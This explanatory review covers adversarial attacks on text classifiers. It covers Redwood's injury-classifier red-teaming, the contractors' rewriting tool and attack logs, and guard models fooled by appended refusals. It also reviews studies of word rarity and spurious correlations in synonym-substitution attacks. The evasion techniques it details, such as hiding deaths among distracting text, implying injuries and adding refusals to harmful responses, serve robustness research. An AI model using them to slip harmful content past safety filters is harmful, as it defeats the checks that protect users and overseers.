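In three rounds, Redwood collected texts that fooled the classifier. In the first, contractors wrote them by hand, guided only by the classifier's score, which added 1,492 labelled texts to the training data. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those texts, adding 12,514 more. In the third, contractors used a purpose-built tool to rewrite injurious excerpts, adding another 4,904.

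A contractor using the tool tried to bring the score below 5% and could change anything in the excerpt, including the three opening sentences, as long as the last sentence still introduced an injury. The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient magnitude. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler called the highlighting "a rough guide" to which tokens to consider replacing.

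Clicking on a token opened a list of substitutes. A second, larger DeBERTa model proposed words that would fit the gap, and the tool sorted them by the score the classifier gave the text with each word in place, so the ranking used measured effects rather than gradient estimates. A contractor who always took the top suggestion would have been doing something close to a greedy search, using the highlighting as a hint about where to start. Contractors contributed mainly by noticing when a suggestion removed the injury or made the text meaningless.

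The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten wrote a harmless sentence in which a friendly wizard makes a nuclear bomb "fizzle out of existence", and the classifier scored it at 47.69%. The tool highlighted "friendly", "wizard" and "fizzle". Changing "fizzle" to "shrink" lowered the score to 34.02%. Accepting the first suggestion for every highlighted word lowered it to 2.62%, but turned the sentence into nonsense about a hologram and a laser sword.

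### One text, edited for 23 minutes

Ziegler and colleagues give a log of one attack on the version of the classifier they had retrained on the handwritten texts. In the original excerpt, a man spots a possible survivor in some rubble and expects to search through more than a hundred bodies. The edits lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.002, just under that version's cutoff. The table shows the main steps.

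| Time | Change | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3:27 | Original text | 67% |
| 3:42 | Many suggested substitutes throughout | 6.6% |
| 3:42 | New clause, written by hand, about finding a survivor | 11% |
| 3:46 | Suggested substitutes and insertions near the end | 0.59% |
| 3:46 | New ending, written by hand, about someone who lived through the attack | 7.2% |
| 3:48 | More suggested substitutes near the end | 0.34% |
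| 3:50 | Final changes, by hand and with the tool | 0.2% |

Suggested substitutes lowered the score, and the two handwritten additions raised it again. Twice, a batch of suggestions near the end of the text cut the score about twentyfold. Several changes removed signs of recent violence. The rubble became overgrowth, and the attack someone had lived through became a border someone was being smuggled towards.

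The bodies stayed in the text, but in one of the later steps they became "mummified" and "rotting". A reader would assume from the original that many people had just died, but might think after the edit that they had died long ago. Some of the fall in the score may therefore be justified, even though the final text still counts as injurious under Redwood's broad definition. The log also leaves out changes the researchers found less interesting, so we can't tell from it how much each word contributed.

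### How much the tool and the retraining helped

Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors attacking the first classifier and the final one, which had been retrained on the texts from all three rounds. Retraining a model on texts that fool it is called adversarial training. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
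| --- | --- | --- |
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool made contractors about one and a half times as fast at defeating the classifier, and adversarial training made this take about twice as long. The slowdown was a modest improvement for a project that aimed at near-perfect reliability. A contractor with the tool could still defeat the final classifier about twice an hour. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on random excerpts, where the classifier missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after.

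The timings can't show how much the saliency highlighting helped by itself, because contractors had either both the highlighting and the ranked substitutes or neither. Ziegler later confirmed that the team never analysed the effect of each. Experiments with automated attacks suggest that the ranked substitutes accounted for most of the benefit, because those attacks improved much more from testing substitutes directly than from ranking words by gradient. To separate the two effects, Redwood would have had to give some contractors the ranked substitutes without the highlighting.

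### Deaths in plain sight

Most of the contractors' successes were borderline cases. Surge AI, the company that supplied many of the contractors, reports that euphemisms, simple abstractions and double negatives failed. Poetic descriptions of bleeding worked better, and so did injuries that the reader had to infer. In one text, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and the text ends with the timer running out.

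Redwood had asked contractors for injurious text with the lowest possible score, so they had good reason to stay near the edge of the definition. Its own researchers looked for blatant failures and found some. The best-known example appears in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), a retrospective that Ziegler posted under that username. A man enjoys "the light and flowers with his love" and says he would like to walk in the garden once more. The last sentence is "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by a shouted list of patrol vehicles, watercraft and night-time spying. The classifier scored this text, which took about 40 minutes to find, at 0.10%, below the final cutoff of 0.18%.

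Astral Codex Ten gives several more examples from Redwood. A sentence in which a man's knees explode and he dies, followed by a long run of sexual spam, scored 0.04%. A stabbing in the middle of a romantic description scored 0.03%. A man who sits in his fireplace and lets the flames "lap at his flesh" scored 0.1%. An advertisement for a music track, in which someone's eyes explode, scored 0.37%, which is low for such an event but too high to pass the final cutoff.

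### Which explanation fits?

One possible explanation, which Astral Codex Ten favours, is that the surrounding words usually appear in harmless sentences. A gentle opening and an ending from another genre both suggest that the passage isn't an action scene, and the death between them is very short. The way the researchers wrote the "eyes exploded" text gives this some support. They revised the shouted list several times, replacing many of its words with the substitutes that lowered the score most. The words after the death therefore helped to hide it, although this doesn't show how the classifier learned to lower its score in response to them.

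Another hint comes from a demonstration in which the generator had to continue a story about a nuclear bomb. Only one of the generator's sentences scored below the 0.8% cutoff, and it was an author's note of the kind fan fiction writers address to their readers. Such notes rarely describe injuries, so the classifier may well have learned that they are safe. If it also lets a romantic setting outweigh "he died instantly", the fault resembles that of the film-review classifier that let "7/10" outweigh a page of prose. Deleting the gentle opening or the closing list and scoring the text again would test this directly, but neither the paper nor the retrospective reports doing so.

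The texts are also very unlike the training data. The generator was unlikely to produce them, and its own style was narrow. The team trained it on the start of an alphabetical archive, so it learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. A classifier may respond almost arbitrarily to such unfamiliar text. The low scores can't confirm this, because the researchers kept only the texts that scored low. Even if strange text scored high on average, a long enough search would find some that scored low.

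Some evidence suggests that the classifier's responses were not purely arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues found that texts written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Quirks that arose by chance in one training run would be less likely to carry over to others. But the versions started from the same pretrained model and shared most of their training texts, so either could be the common cause. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for the classifier's response to the story about Jackie and the crate, which uses ordinary words in an ordinary way.

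That story fits a capability failure much better, because no word in its last sentence describes an injury and the classifier has to connect the timer with the crate. Ziegler and colleagues think that many of the failures were due to the limits of a small model. Surge AI's experience supports this, since implied injuries fooled the classifier where simple euphemisms did not.

But the exploding eyes example is hard to explain as a capability failure. A classifier that catches all but two or three of 2,447 injuries can surely recognize a sentence saying that someone died. An informal experiment by Quintin Pope, in the comments under dmz's retrospective, also suggests that a model can understand such a text and still misclassify it. Pope asked GPT-3 whether the text contained violence or injury, and it answered incorrectly. When he had it go through the text step by step, it identified the violence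 when it reached the exploding eyes.

Nate Thomas, the Redwood researcher who had constructed the text, replied that another model's success was unsurprising because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. He argued that the relevant question was how easily the same tools could find failures in the new model. Pope hadn't tried that, and had adjusted the wording of the request to get reliable reasoning. Still, GPT-3 had the information needed to find the injury but did not use it when it answered directly.

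The failures therefore probably have at least two causes. Weak comprehension is a good explanation for the failures on texts that only implied an injury, which made up most of the contractors' texts. When a text plainly stated a death, the surrounding words more likely outweighed the clause that stated it.

Counting words in the training data could help test this. If words like "flowers" or "watercraft" appeared almost entirely in harmless excerpts, that would support the first explanation. If they hardly appeared at all, unfamiliarity would look more likely. No published study seems to have made this count, although Redwood released the adversarial texts and the classifiers, and the fan fiction archive is public.

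In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained a DeBERTa model on Redwood's data. They mention shortcut learning as a partial explanation for the limits of adversarial training in general, but their experiments compare training methods and don't examine which words the classifier used. Their method disturbs the model's internal representations during training. Compared with disturbing the embeddings, it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to Redwood's adversarial texts by only about 1%.

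### What the classifier learned from the attacks

Redwood first announced its results in an optimistic tone that dmz regrets. A follow-up analysis showed that the classifier had learned little from the rewritten texts. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the held-out rewrites harmless. Ziegler and colleagues counted 67% of those texts as injurious, so the classifier must have missed nearly all of the injurious ones.

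This is compatible with the longer attack times. The final classifier caught many of the texts that had fooled earlier versions, but at a cutoff of only 0.18%. Adversarial training seems to have raised the scores of such texts just enough to cross that cutoff, but nowhere near 50%. The retrospective attributes this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

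Even the gains at the strict cutoff may not mean that the classifier got better at recognizing injury. Ziegler suspects that it learned the "telltale signs" of texts made with Redwood's attacks and became more likely to flag them. This would have helped it in training, because 62% of the rewrites made with the tool were injurious, compared with 10% of the original excerpts. The stilted phrasing that comes from replacing many words was therefore a superficial cue for injury.

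If so, adversarial training replaced some of the old shortcuts with a new one. The idea is testable, because 38% of the rewrites in the training data were harmless. If the final classifier scored new harmless rewrites higher than equally harmless ordinary text, it would be reacting to the editing. The retrospective reports no such test. The exploding-eyes text, which is about as stilted as any, shows that the classifier's sensitivity to stilted writing was limited.

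The way Redwood collected the texts made such narrow learning more likely. Ziegler told Filan that contractors relied on a few strategies, and the team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. With frequent updates, each strategy would soon have stopped working, and contractors would have had to find others. The retrospective also recommends asking contractors for the most blatant failures instead of those with the lowest scores.

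Its other main recommendation is to change the task. Under Redwood's definition, a classifier could fail just because it didn't follow the story, and such failures reveal little about whether training can make a capable model reliable. Counting only vividly described injuries would have removed many of these cases. The team planned to continue with simpler tasks that a program could check. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that the researchers working on adversarial training later left, basically because the project "wasn't going super well".

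### Safety classifiers in 2026

Classifiers that filter harmful text, usually called guards or guardrails, are now standard in AI products. Many are far larger than Redwood's. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and can produce an explanation of its decision on request. Training data still matters a great deal at this size. Three versions trained on different datasets each did best on a different benchmark, beating the weakest version by up to 15 points.

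Developers also routinely attack these systems while building them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic generated training texts with language models, built automated attacks, and recruited outside attackers through a bug-bounty programme.

Pope's experiment suggested that reasoning before answering might prevent failures like Redwood's, and some guards now do this, but its value is disputed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that reads a text once performed about as well as a much larger guard that reasons first. The larger guard's answer was in effect already determined before it began to reason. But the paper acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Texts like Redwood's, where a death is hidden among distractions, would be a harder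 test.

Larger guards still learn shortcuts, and in one case researchers have made the kind of count that is missing for Redwood's classifier. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guards that judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful. In one widely used training set, 10,651 responses to harmful requests contained a refusal, and all were labeled "unharmful". A guard could therefore learn to treat any response containing a refusal as safe, even if it also contains harmful material.

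To test for this, the researchers added a short refusal to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter guard trained on that dataset, at least one of three refusals changed the verdict to "unharmful" for 37.7% of the responses, compared with 0.7% for unrelated sentences. Guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses were barely more sensitive to refusals than to other sentences.

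Larger size and reasoning gave only partial protection. In the three families of guards with two sizes, the smaller version was usually more vulnerable, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average. An 8-billion-parameter guard that reasons before answering still changed its verdict for 16.0% of the harmful responses when the researchers added a refusal, compared with 5.7% when they added the unrelated sentences.

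## Are the exploited words rare in the training data?

Nobody seems to have counted how often the words behind the failures of Redwood's classifier occur in its training data, but Mozes and colleagues made such counts for film reviews. They attacked RoBERTa, CNN and LSTM sentiment classifiers by replacing words, and found that the substitutes were much rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. They then built a detector based on this difference. Rarity may not be what makes the classifiers fail, though, because most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

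### The frequency gap

Mozes and colleagues ran four attacks on 2,000 IMDb test reviews and all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences:

- **Random** picks words at random and replaces them with random synonyms from WordNet.
- **Prioritized** also picks the words at random, but chooses the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
- **Genetic** keeps a population of edited texts and goes on editing the most promising ones.
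- **PWWS** ranks words mainly by the measured effect of their best synonym.

The table gives the results for RoBERTa. Frequencies are natural logarithms of the number of occurrences in the training data, so a difference of 1 means about 2.7 times as many occurrences. Without an attack, RoBERTa correctly labelled 93.4% of the IMDb reviews and 94.9% of the SST-2 sentences.

| Data and attack (Mozes and colleagues) | Replaced words | Substitutes | Substitutes seen in training | Accuracy under attack |
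| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb, Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 87.3% |
| IMDb, Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 41.5% |
| IMDb, Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 47.7% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 41.0% |
| SST-2, Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 87.2% |
| SST-2, Prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 68.9% |
| SST-2, Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 40.8% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 57.4% |

For PWWS on IMDb, the means of 6.9 and 4.4 correspond to about 990 occurrences for replaced words and 80 for their substitutes. A typical substitute was about twelve times rarer than a typical replaced word, but it still appeared dozens of times in the training data. On SST-2, the counts were about 120 and 18.

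Mozes and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Cohen's d was 1.0 for PWWS on IMDb and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the other attacks. Even at 1.0, the frequencies of the substitutes and the replaced words overlap a lot. If both sets of log frequencies followed a bell curve, a random substitute would be more common than a random replaced word about a quarter of the time.

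Some substitutes never occurred in the training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. On IMDb the frequency gap narrowed but stayed large. PWWS's substitutes were about seven times rarer than the words they replaced, instead of twelve, and the effect size d fell from 1.0 to 0.9. On SST-2 the gap shrank much more, with d falling from 0.9 to 0.4 for PWWS and from 1.2 to 0.4 for Genetic. If the averages count unseen words as zero, as the paper's examples seem to, almost half of Genetic's substitutes on SST-2 were absent from the training data, compared with about an eighth of PWWS's on IMDb.

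### A detector built on rarity

The detector, called frequency-guided word substitution, replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier changes its mind. It works like this on "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which PWWS had edited to include "impertinent" and "odoriferous":

1. It finds the words whose training frequency is below a threshold. These include "impertinent" and "odoriferous".
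2. For each one, it collects WordNet synonyms and the nearest neighbours in a set of pretrained embeddings, and takes the candidate that is most frequent in the training data. Here that gives "smart" and "sweet".
3. It makes each replacement if the candidate is more frequent than the word in the text.
4. It runs the classifier again. If confidence in the label of the unrepaired text has fallen by more than a second threshold, it flags the text as adversarial. In the example, confidence in "negative" falls from 56.3% to about 0.1%.

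Mozes and colleagues set the second threshold so that the detector would flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. It then caught 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks on RoBERTa for IMDb and 65.6% for SST-2, and flagged 9.3% and 11.4% of clean test texts. An earlier detector, which uses two trained BERT models, caught 66.2% and 59.6% at similar false-alarm rates. The replacements also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked IMDb reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%, and lowered its accuracy on clean reviews by only 0.2 points.

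The detector's mistakes show that rarity is only a loose sign of an attack. It missed an edit that changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", presumably because "ancient", with about 160 occurrences, was too common to replace. It also wrongly flagged an enthusiastic DVD review after changing "wholeheartedly" in "i wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree", among other changes.

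The detector's successes don't establish that rare words cause the errors either, because it often puts the original word back. In the romantic comedy example, it removed two rare words and also restored two words of praise, and either change could have repaired the prediction. Restoring the original is also easier when the detector and the attack draw on the same synonyms. In a comparison with their own detector, GradMask, Moon and colleagues measured this detector's AUROC for RoBERTa on IMDb. It was 90.9% against PWWS, which uses WordNet, but only 66.6% against BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions. They suggest that the difference in synonym sources explains the gap.

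### Random synonyms are rarer still

The Random attack is the best evidence against a simple link between rarity and failure. On IMDb, the words it replaced typically occurred 2,000 times and their substitutes 30 times, a much wider gap than PWWS's. But RoBERTa still labelled 87.3% of the randomly edited reviews correctly, compared with 41.0% of those edited by PWWS. If a large drop in frequency were enough to mislead the classifier, Random should have been the stronger attack.

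Much of the gap must therefore come from synonym substitution itself. A word like "good" has few synonyms that are as common as it is, and WordNet also lists words from remote senses. Any program that replaces common words with WordNet synonyms will make a text's words rarer, whether or not it is designed to fool a classifier. Random synonyms are therefore the useful baseline for an attack's substitutes, and compared with them, PWWS's substitutes are fairly common.

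In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on IMDb and AG News. Of the successful edits, 91% lowered the average training frequency of the words in the text. Random synonyms must often lower it too, so this percentage alone is weak evidence about why the attacks worked.

In a more direct test, Lu and colleagues also used random substitution to make two versions of each IMDb test review, one with a lower average word frequency and one with a higher one. A CNN was about as confident in the correct label for the higher-frequency versions as for the originals, but less confident for the lower-frequency ones. So rare substitutes do hurt this kind of model more than common ones, but they may also be worse synonyms. For example, "odoriferous" is a rare synonym for "sweet", but it doesn't mean what a critic means by calling a comedy sweet.

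### How a rare word could mislead a classifier

The rarity explanation could still fit the Random result if rare words have erratic effects. Those effects would mostly cancel out when a program chooses synonyms at random, but not when an attack searches for the most damaging one.

Poorly trained embeddings are one source of erratic effects. If a rare word's embedding is still close to its random starting point, the word may raise or lower the logit. Suppose the effects of rare and common synonyms both average zero, with standard deviations of 0.5 for rare synonyms and 0.1 for common ones. With ten candidates for a word, the worst rare synonym will lower the logit by about 0.77 on average, and the worst common one by about 0.15. If an attack replaces five words and the effects add up, a classifier that was 90% confident of the correct label ends up 16% confident with rare synonyms and 81%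 confident with common ones. Random replacements from either group would leave its confidence at about 90% on average.

A word that occurs in only a few training texts could have a similar effect if most of them happen to share a label. If half the training texts are positive, a word that occurs in three of them has a one in four chance of appearing with only one label. Large imbalances are much less likely for more frequent words. For a word in 80 texts, the share of positive ones will be within about 11 percentage points of half 95% of the time. Chance imbalance is therefore a poor explanation for the typical PWWS substitute on IMDb, although such a word can still occur mostly with one label for some other reason.

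If the erratic-effects explanation is right, the most damaging synonyms should be rarer than random ones, because rare words produce more of the extreme effects. Random and Prioritized both choose the words to replace at random and differ only in how they choose the synonym, so comparing them tests this prediction. The table shows the average log frequencies of their IMDb substitutes, converted to counts and excluding words that never occurred in training.

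| Model on IMDb (from the figures of Mozes and colleagues) | Random synonym | Most damaging synonym | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, most damaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 81 | 25 | 64.7% | 3.2% |
| CNN | 81 | 49 | 73.0% | 14.0% |
| RoBERTa | 81 | 81 | 87.3% | 41.5% |

As predicted, the most damaging synonyms were rarer than random ones for the LSTM and the CNN. On IMDb, they were about three times rarer for the LSTM. The differences on SST-2 were in the same direction but smaller. For RoBERTa, the most damaging synonyms were no rarer than random ones on either dataset, even though using them more than halved its accuracy on IMDb.

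Pretraining is the obvious candidate to explain the difference, since RoBERTa had often already seen words that were rare in the reviews. But the models differ in other ways too, and the LSTM and CNN also started from pretrained word embeddings. Those embeddings make it less likely that random starting points explain the two models' errors.

Words that the models had never seen seem to matter less than words they had seen a few times. Mozes and colleagues compared their frequency-guided repair with a simpler one that replaces only unseen words, each with a random related word. On IMDb reviews attacked by PWWS, the simpler repair raised the LSTM's accuracy from 1.6% to 17.3%, while the frequency-guided one raised it to 57.1%. An LSTM of this kind usually receives a placeholder in place of an unseen word, so substituting an unseen word does little more than delete the original.

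### Attacks without rare words

If attacks need rare words, a classifier that uses only common words should be hard to attack. Moon and colleagues trained RoBERTa and DistilBERT to use only the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary, masking the rest. Accuracy on clean texts fell only slightly. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb went from 95.3% to 95.2%, and the largest drop, for DistilBERT on AG News, was under four points.

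The restriction also gave no consistent protection. PWWS cut the restricted RoBERTa's accuracy to 7.6% on IMDb and 30.8% on AG News, overturning about 92% and 68% of its correct predictions. In the researchers' main experiments with ordinary RoBERTa models, the attack overturned 87% and 66%. For DistilBERT, the restriction made the attack less successful on IMDb but more successful on AG News.

Moon and colleagues conclude that infrequent words can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, and the experiment supports this. It doesn't show that frequent substitutes caused all the errors, because PWWS could still insert rare words, which were masked in the model's input. Only 44% of the substitutes used against RoBERTa on AG News were in the frequent vocabulary, compared with between 67% and 72% in the other three tests. The remaining edits just hid the original word, so a classifier that fails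 after one has lost a cue it relied on, whatever the substitute was. Some words counted as "frequent" may also be fairly rare, since the top tenth of a vocabulary can include words that occur only a few dozen times.

Mozes and colleagues tried the opposite restriction in a preliminary experiment, allowing the attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks became substantially weaker, as one would expect if rarity mattered. But the restriction also left fewer candidates for each word, which weakens an attack whatever the candidates are. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), which attacks large language models used as classifiers, likewise reports that success rises with the number of synonyms available per word. A fair test would compare an attack limited to equally frequent substitutes with one that has the same number of candidates per word, chosen without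 regard to frequency.

Even a common word can be part of an unusual phrase. One of PWWS's edits changed "decided to check it out" to "decided to stop it out". "Stop" is more common than "check" in the training reviews, with about 690 occurrences against 490. The edit also changed "good fun" to "undecomposed fun", so it isn't clear how much "stop" contributed to the changed label.

Lu and colleagues tried to capture this by counting pairs of neighbouring words. The average frequency of word pairs fell in 94% of the attacks, compared with 91% for single words. In one case, replacing "impressed" with "stunning" introduced a more frequent word, but the pairs it formed with its neighbours never occurred in the training data. Again, the percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline, because replacing a word in a sentence usually breaks up familiar pairs.

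In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat adversarial texts as departures from normal language and don't use word counts. Their detector hides a word, has a pretrained language model fill the gap with likely alternatives, and records how often the classifier's label changes, so it can respond to a common word in the wrong place. They report that it outperforms both GradMask and the frequency-guided detector. This fits the idea that context matters as well as the word, although filling the gap may also undo the attack by restoring something close to the original.

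Lu and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts in which they shifted words towards rarer synonyms, then measured accuracy under PWWS and two other attacks. Averaged over the three models on IMDb, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 67.8%. Choosing synonyms by gradient gave 68.2%, and guiding the choice by word pairs gave 69.3%. These gains don't strongly support the rarity explanation, because training on synonyms chosen without regard to frequency also helps. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on randomly sampled synonyms, favouring loose ones and ignoring frequency, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News. The classifiers may simply have needed to see more substituted texts with their original labels.

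### Edits written by people

A person attacking a classifier can use any word that fits, not only the synonyms in an attack program's database. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 crowdworkers attack a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDb reviews. The participants could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each round of changes, they saw the classifier's prediction and highlighting that showed how much its confidence depended on each word.

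Participants changed the predicted label for 48.8% of the reviews, while TextFooler did so for 99.4%. Participants' successful edits that also kept the sentiment took 10.9 queries to the classifier on average, while TextFooler needed 515. In one successful edit, a participant softened a bad review with everyday words, replacing "dullest" with "simplest" and "sweet" with "delightful", and separate judges still rated it as clearly negative. According to the judges, however, only 58% of the participants' successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's.

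In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the frequencies of replaced words and their substitutes in the edits that preserved sentiment. The table shows the drop in log frequency and how many times rarer that makes the substitutes.

| Source of edits (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin) | Difference in log frequency | Times rarer | Cohen's d |
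| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 11 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 | 0.8 |

People fooled the classifier with words that were nearly as common as the ones they replaced. An attack can therefore succeed without the large frequency gap seen in the automatic attacks, which may depend heavily on where the programs get their synonyms. BAE's substitutes were rare too, so common words can't explain the frequency-guided detector's poor results against it.

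The frequency gap was also about the same for successful and unsuccessful edits. For people it was 0.5 when the label changed and 0.6 when it didn't, for Genetic 1.4 and 1.5, and for BAE 1.9 and 2.0. Saliency was a better predictor, since human edits were more likely to succeed when they replaced more salient words, but the correlation was only 0.26. Both results suggest that losing the original word was a cause of the errors, but the sample is small, because at most about 50 of the successful human edits preserved the sentiment.

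### Rare words and large language models

All of these studies count words in the labelled data, but a pretrained model has also learned from other text. "Odoriferous" may be missing from the film reviews and still occur thousands of times in the pretraining text. The classifier can then have learned the word's meaning without any labelled example of how it bears on a review. Some words are rare in the pretraining data too. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests how well language models have learned such words. It swaps equally rare words between two sentences and checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the originals. The paper notes that a word may occur too few times for a model to learn its meaning from context.

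Large language models also do worse on rarer wording. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite questions in more and less common words, and kept a pair only if three annotators agreed that the meaning was the same. On school mathematics problems, the rarer wording lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.6% for DeepSeek-V3, from 68.7% to 60.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 88.8% to 80.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. On commonsense questions, accuracy fell by about two points for each model.

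The human check on meaning makes this better evidence than most of the attack studies, but the test doesn't isolate rarity. The rarer versions of the mathematics problems were also about two school grades harder to read, by a standard formula, and had somewhat more complex syntax. The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they estimated word frequency from public text collections. They also rewrote whole questions, so the drop doesn't show how a single rare word affects a sentiment label. All three models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

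Attack programs still produce odd vocabulary. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a reviewer praises a "powerful , naturally dramatic" piece of low-budget filmmaking. One edited version replaces "dramatic" with "prodigious", another replaces it with "whopping", and a third changes only "powerful", replacing it with "short".

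## Are the exploited words superficial correlates of the label?

A rare word can also correlate with the label, and researchers can't tell from its number of occurrences whether its rarity or this correlation makes it exploitable. They therefore also measure how strongly each word correlates with a label, but they disagree about how to decide whether a correlation is superficial.

### Two measures of association

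Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how common a label is among a word's occurrences with how common it is overall:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [p(label | word) / p(label)]

A PMI of 0 means the label is as common in texts that contain the word as it is in general. A PMI of 1 bit means it is twice as common. The formula does not account for how often the word occurs.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic instead:

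z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as n grows. When half of all texts are positive, z simplifies to the number of positive occurrences minus the number of negative ones, divided by √n.

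The table applies both measures to three imaginary words in a dataset where half the texts are positive.

| Occurrences | Share positive | z | PMI (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 4 / √4 = 2 | log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 |
| 25 | 80% | 15 / √25 = 3 | log₂(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 400 / √10,000 = 4 | log₂(0.52 / 0.5) ≈ 0.06 |

PMI ranks the rarest word first and z ranks it last, because PMI measures how strongly a word and the label are connected in the data, while z measures how hard that connection would be to explain by chance. Four positive texts out of four would happen by luck one time in 16, and a large vocabulary contains many words that occur four times. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once and corrected for the number of tests, which raises the required z to about 5, a threshold none of the three words would meet.

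Whether a pattern arose by chance matters less in training a classifier than in statistics, because training uses the texts as they are. The four positive texts raise the word's effect on the "positive" logit even if the pattern would not hold in new texts, but they give training few opportunities to raise it. The word with 10,000 occurrences gives far more opportunities, although most of them cancel out and leave a surplus of only 400. Neither measure alone predicts what a classifier will learn.

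Many researchers reduce the PMI of rare words by adding a constant to every count. If we add 100 to each word's positive and negative counts, the PMIs become about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06, and the word with 25 occurrences ranks highest. Whether exploited words are "highly correlated" with a label therefore depends on the measure.

### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They give the example of "amazing", which is associated with positive reviews but can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the review by how its words combine. On this view, a model that relies on the correlation has learned how often reviewers use the word in each way instead of how language works. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem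 if no word by itself gives any information about the label.

They then show why real datasets will almost never meet this standard. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the data collectors discard a share r of the negative texts that contain it and draw again. The share of the word's occurrences that are in positive texts becomes 1/(2 − r). If r is 10%, that share is 52.6%, and z will pass 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't correct it.

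In SNLI, the inference dataset, they found far more words significantly correlated with a label than an analysis based on PMI would suggest. Some were as ordinary as "for" and "to", which had the highest z for the neutral label. To test whether a model had learned such correlations, they gave one-word inputs to a relative of BERT, using the 50 words with the highest z for each label and the 50 with the lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. In a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points.

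These differences suggest that the model learned weak correlations as well as strong ones. But Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and models can give confident answers to meaningless fragments. A word might have much less influence in a full sentence.

The claim that all these correlations are spurious is more controversial. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests it with a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". If the writers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Kaushik and colleagues' test therefore distinguishes the two words. PMI and z can't, because they use only counts and so give "pizza" the same score as an adjective with the same counts.

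Conversely, a word can help determine the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that writers use negation half the time, whatever their opinion, so that "wasn't delicious" is as common as "was disappointing". "Delicious" then occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences, and its PMI is 0, but changing it to "disappointing" still reverses the sentiment of any sentence.

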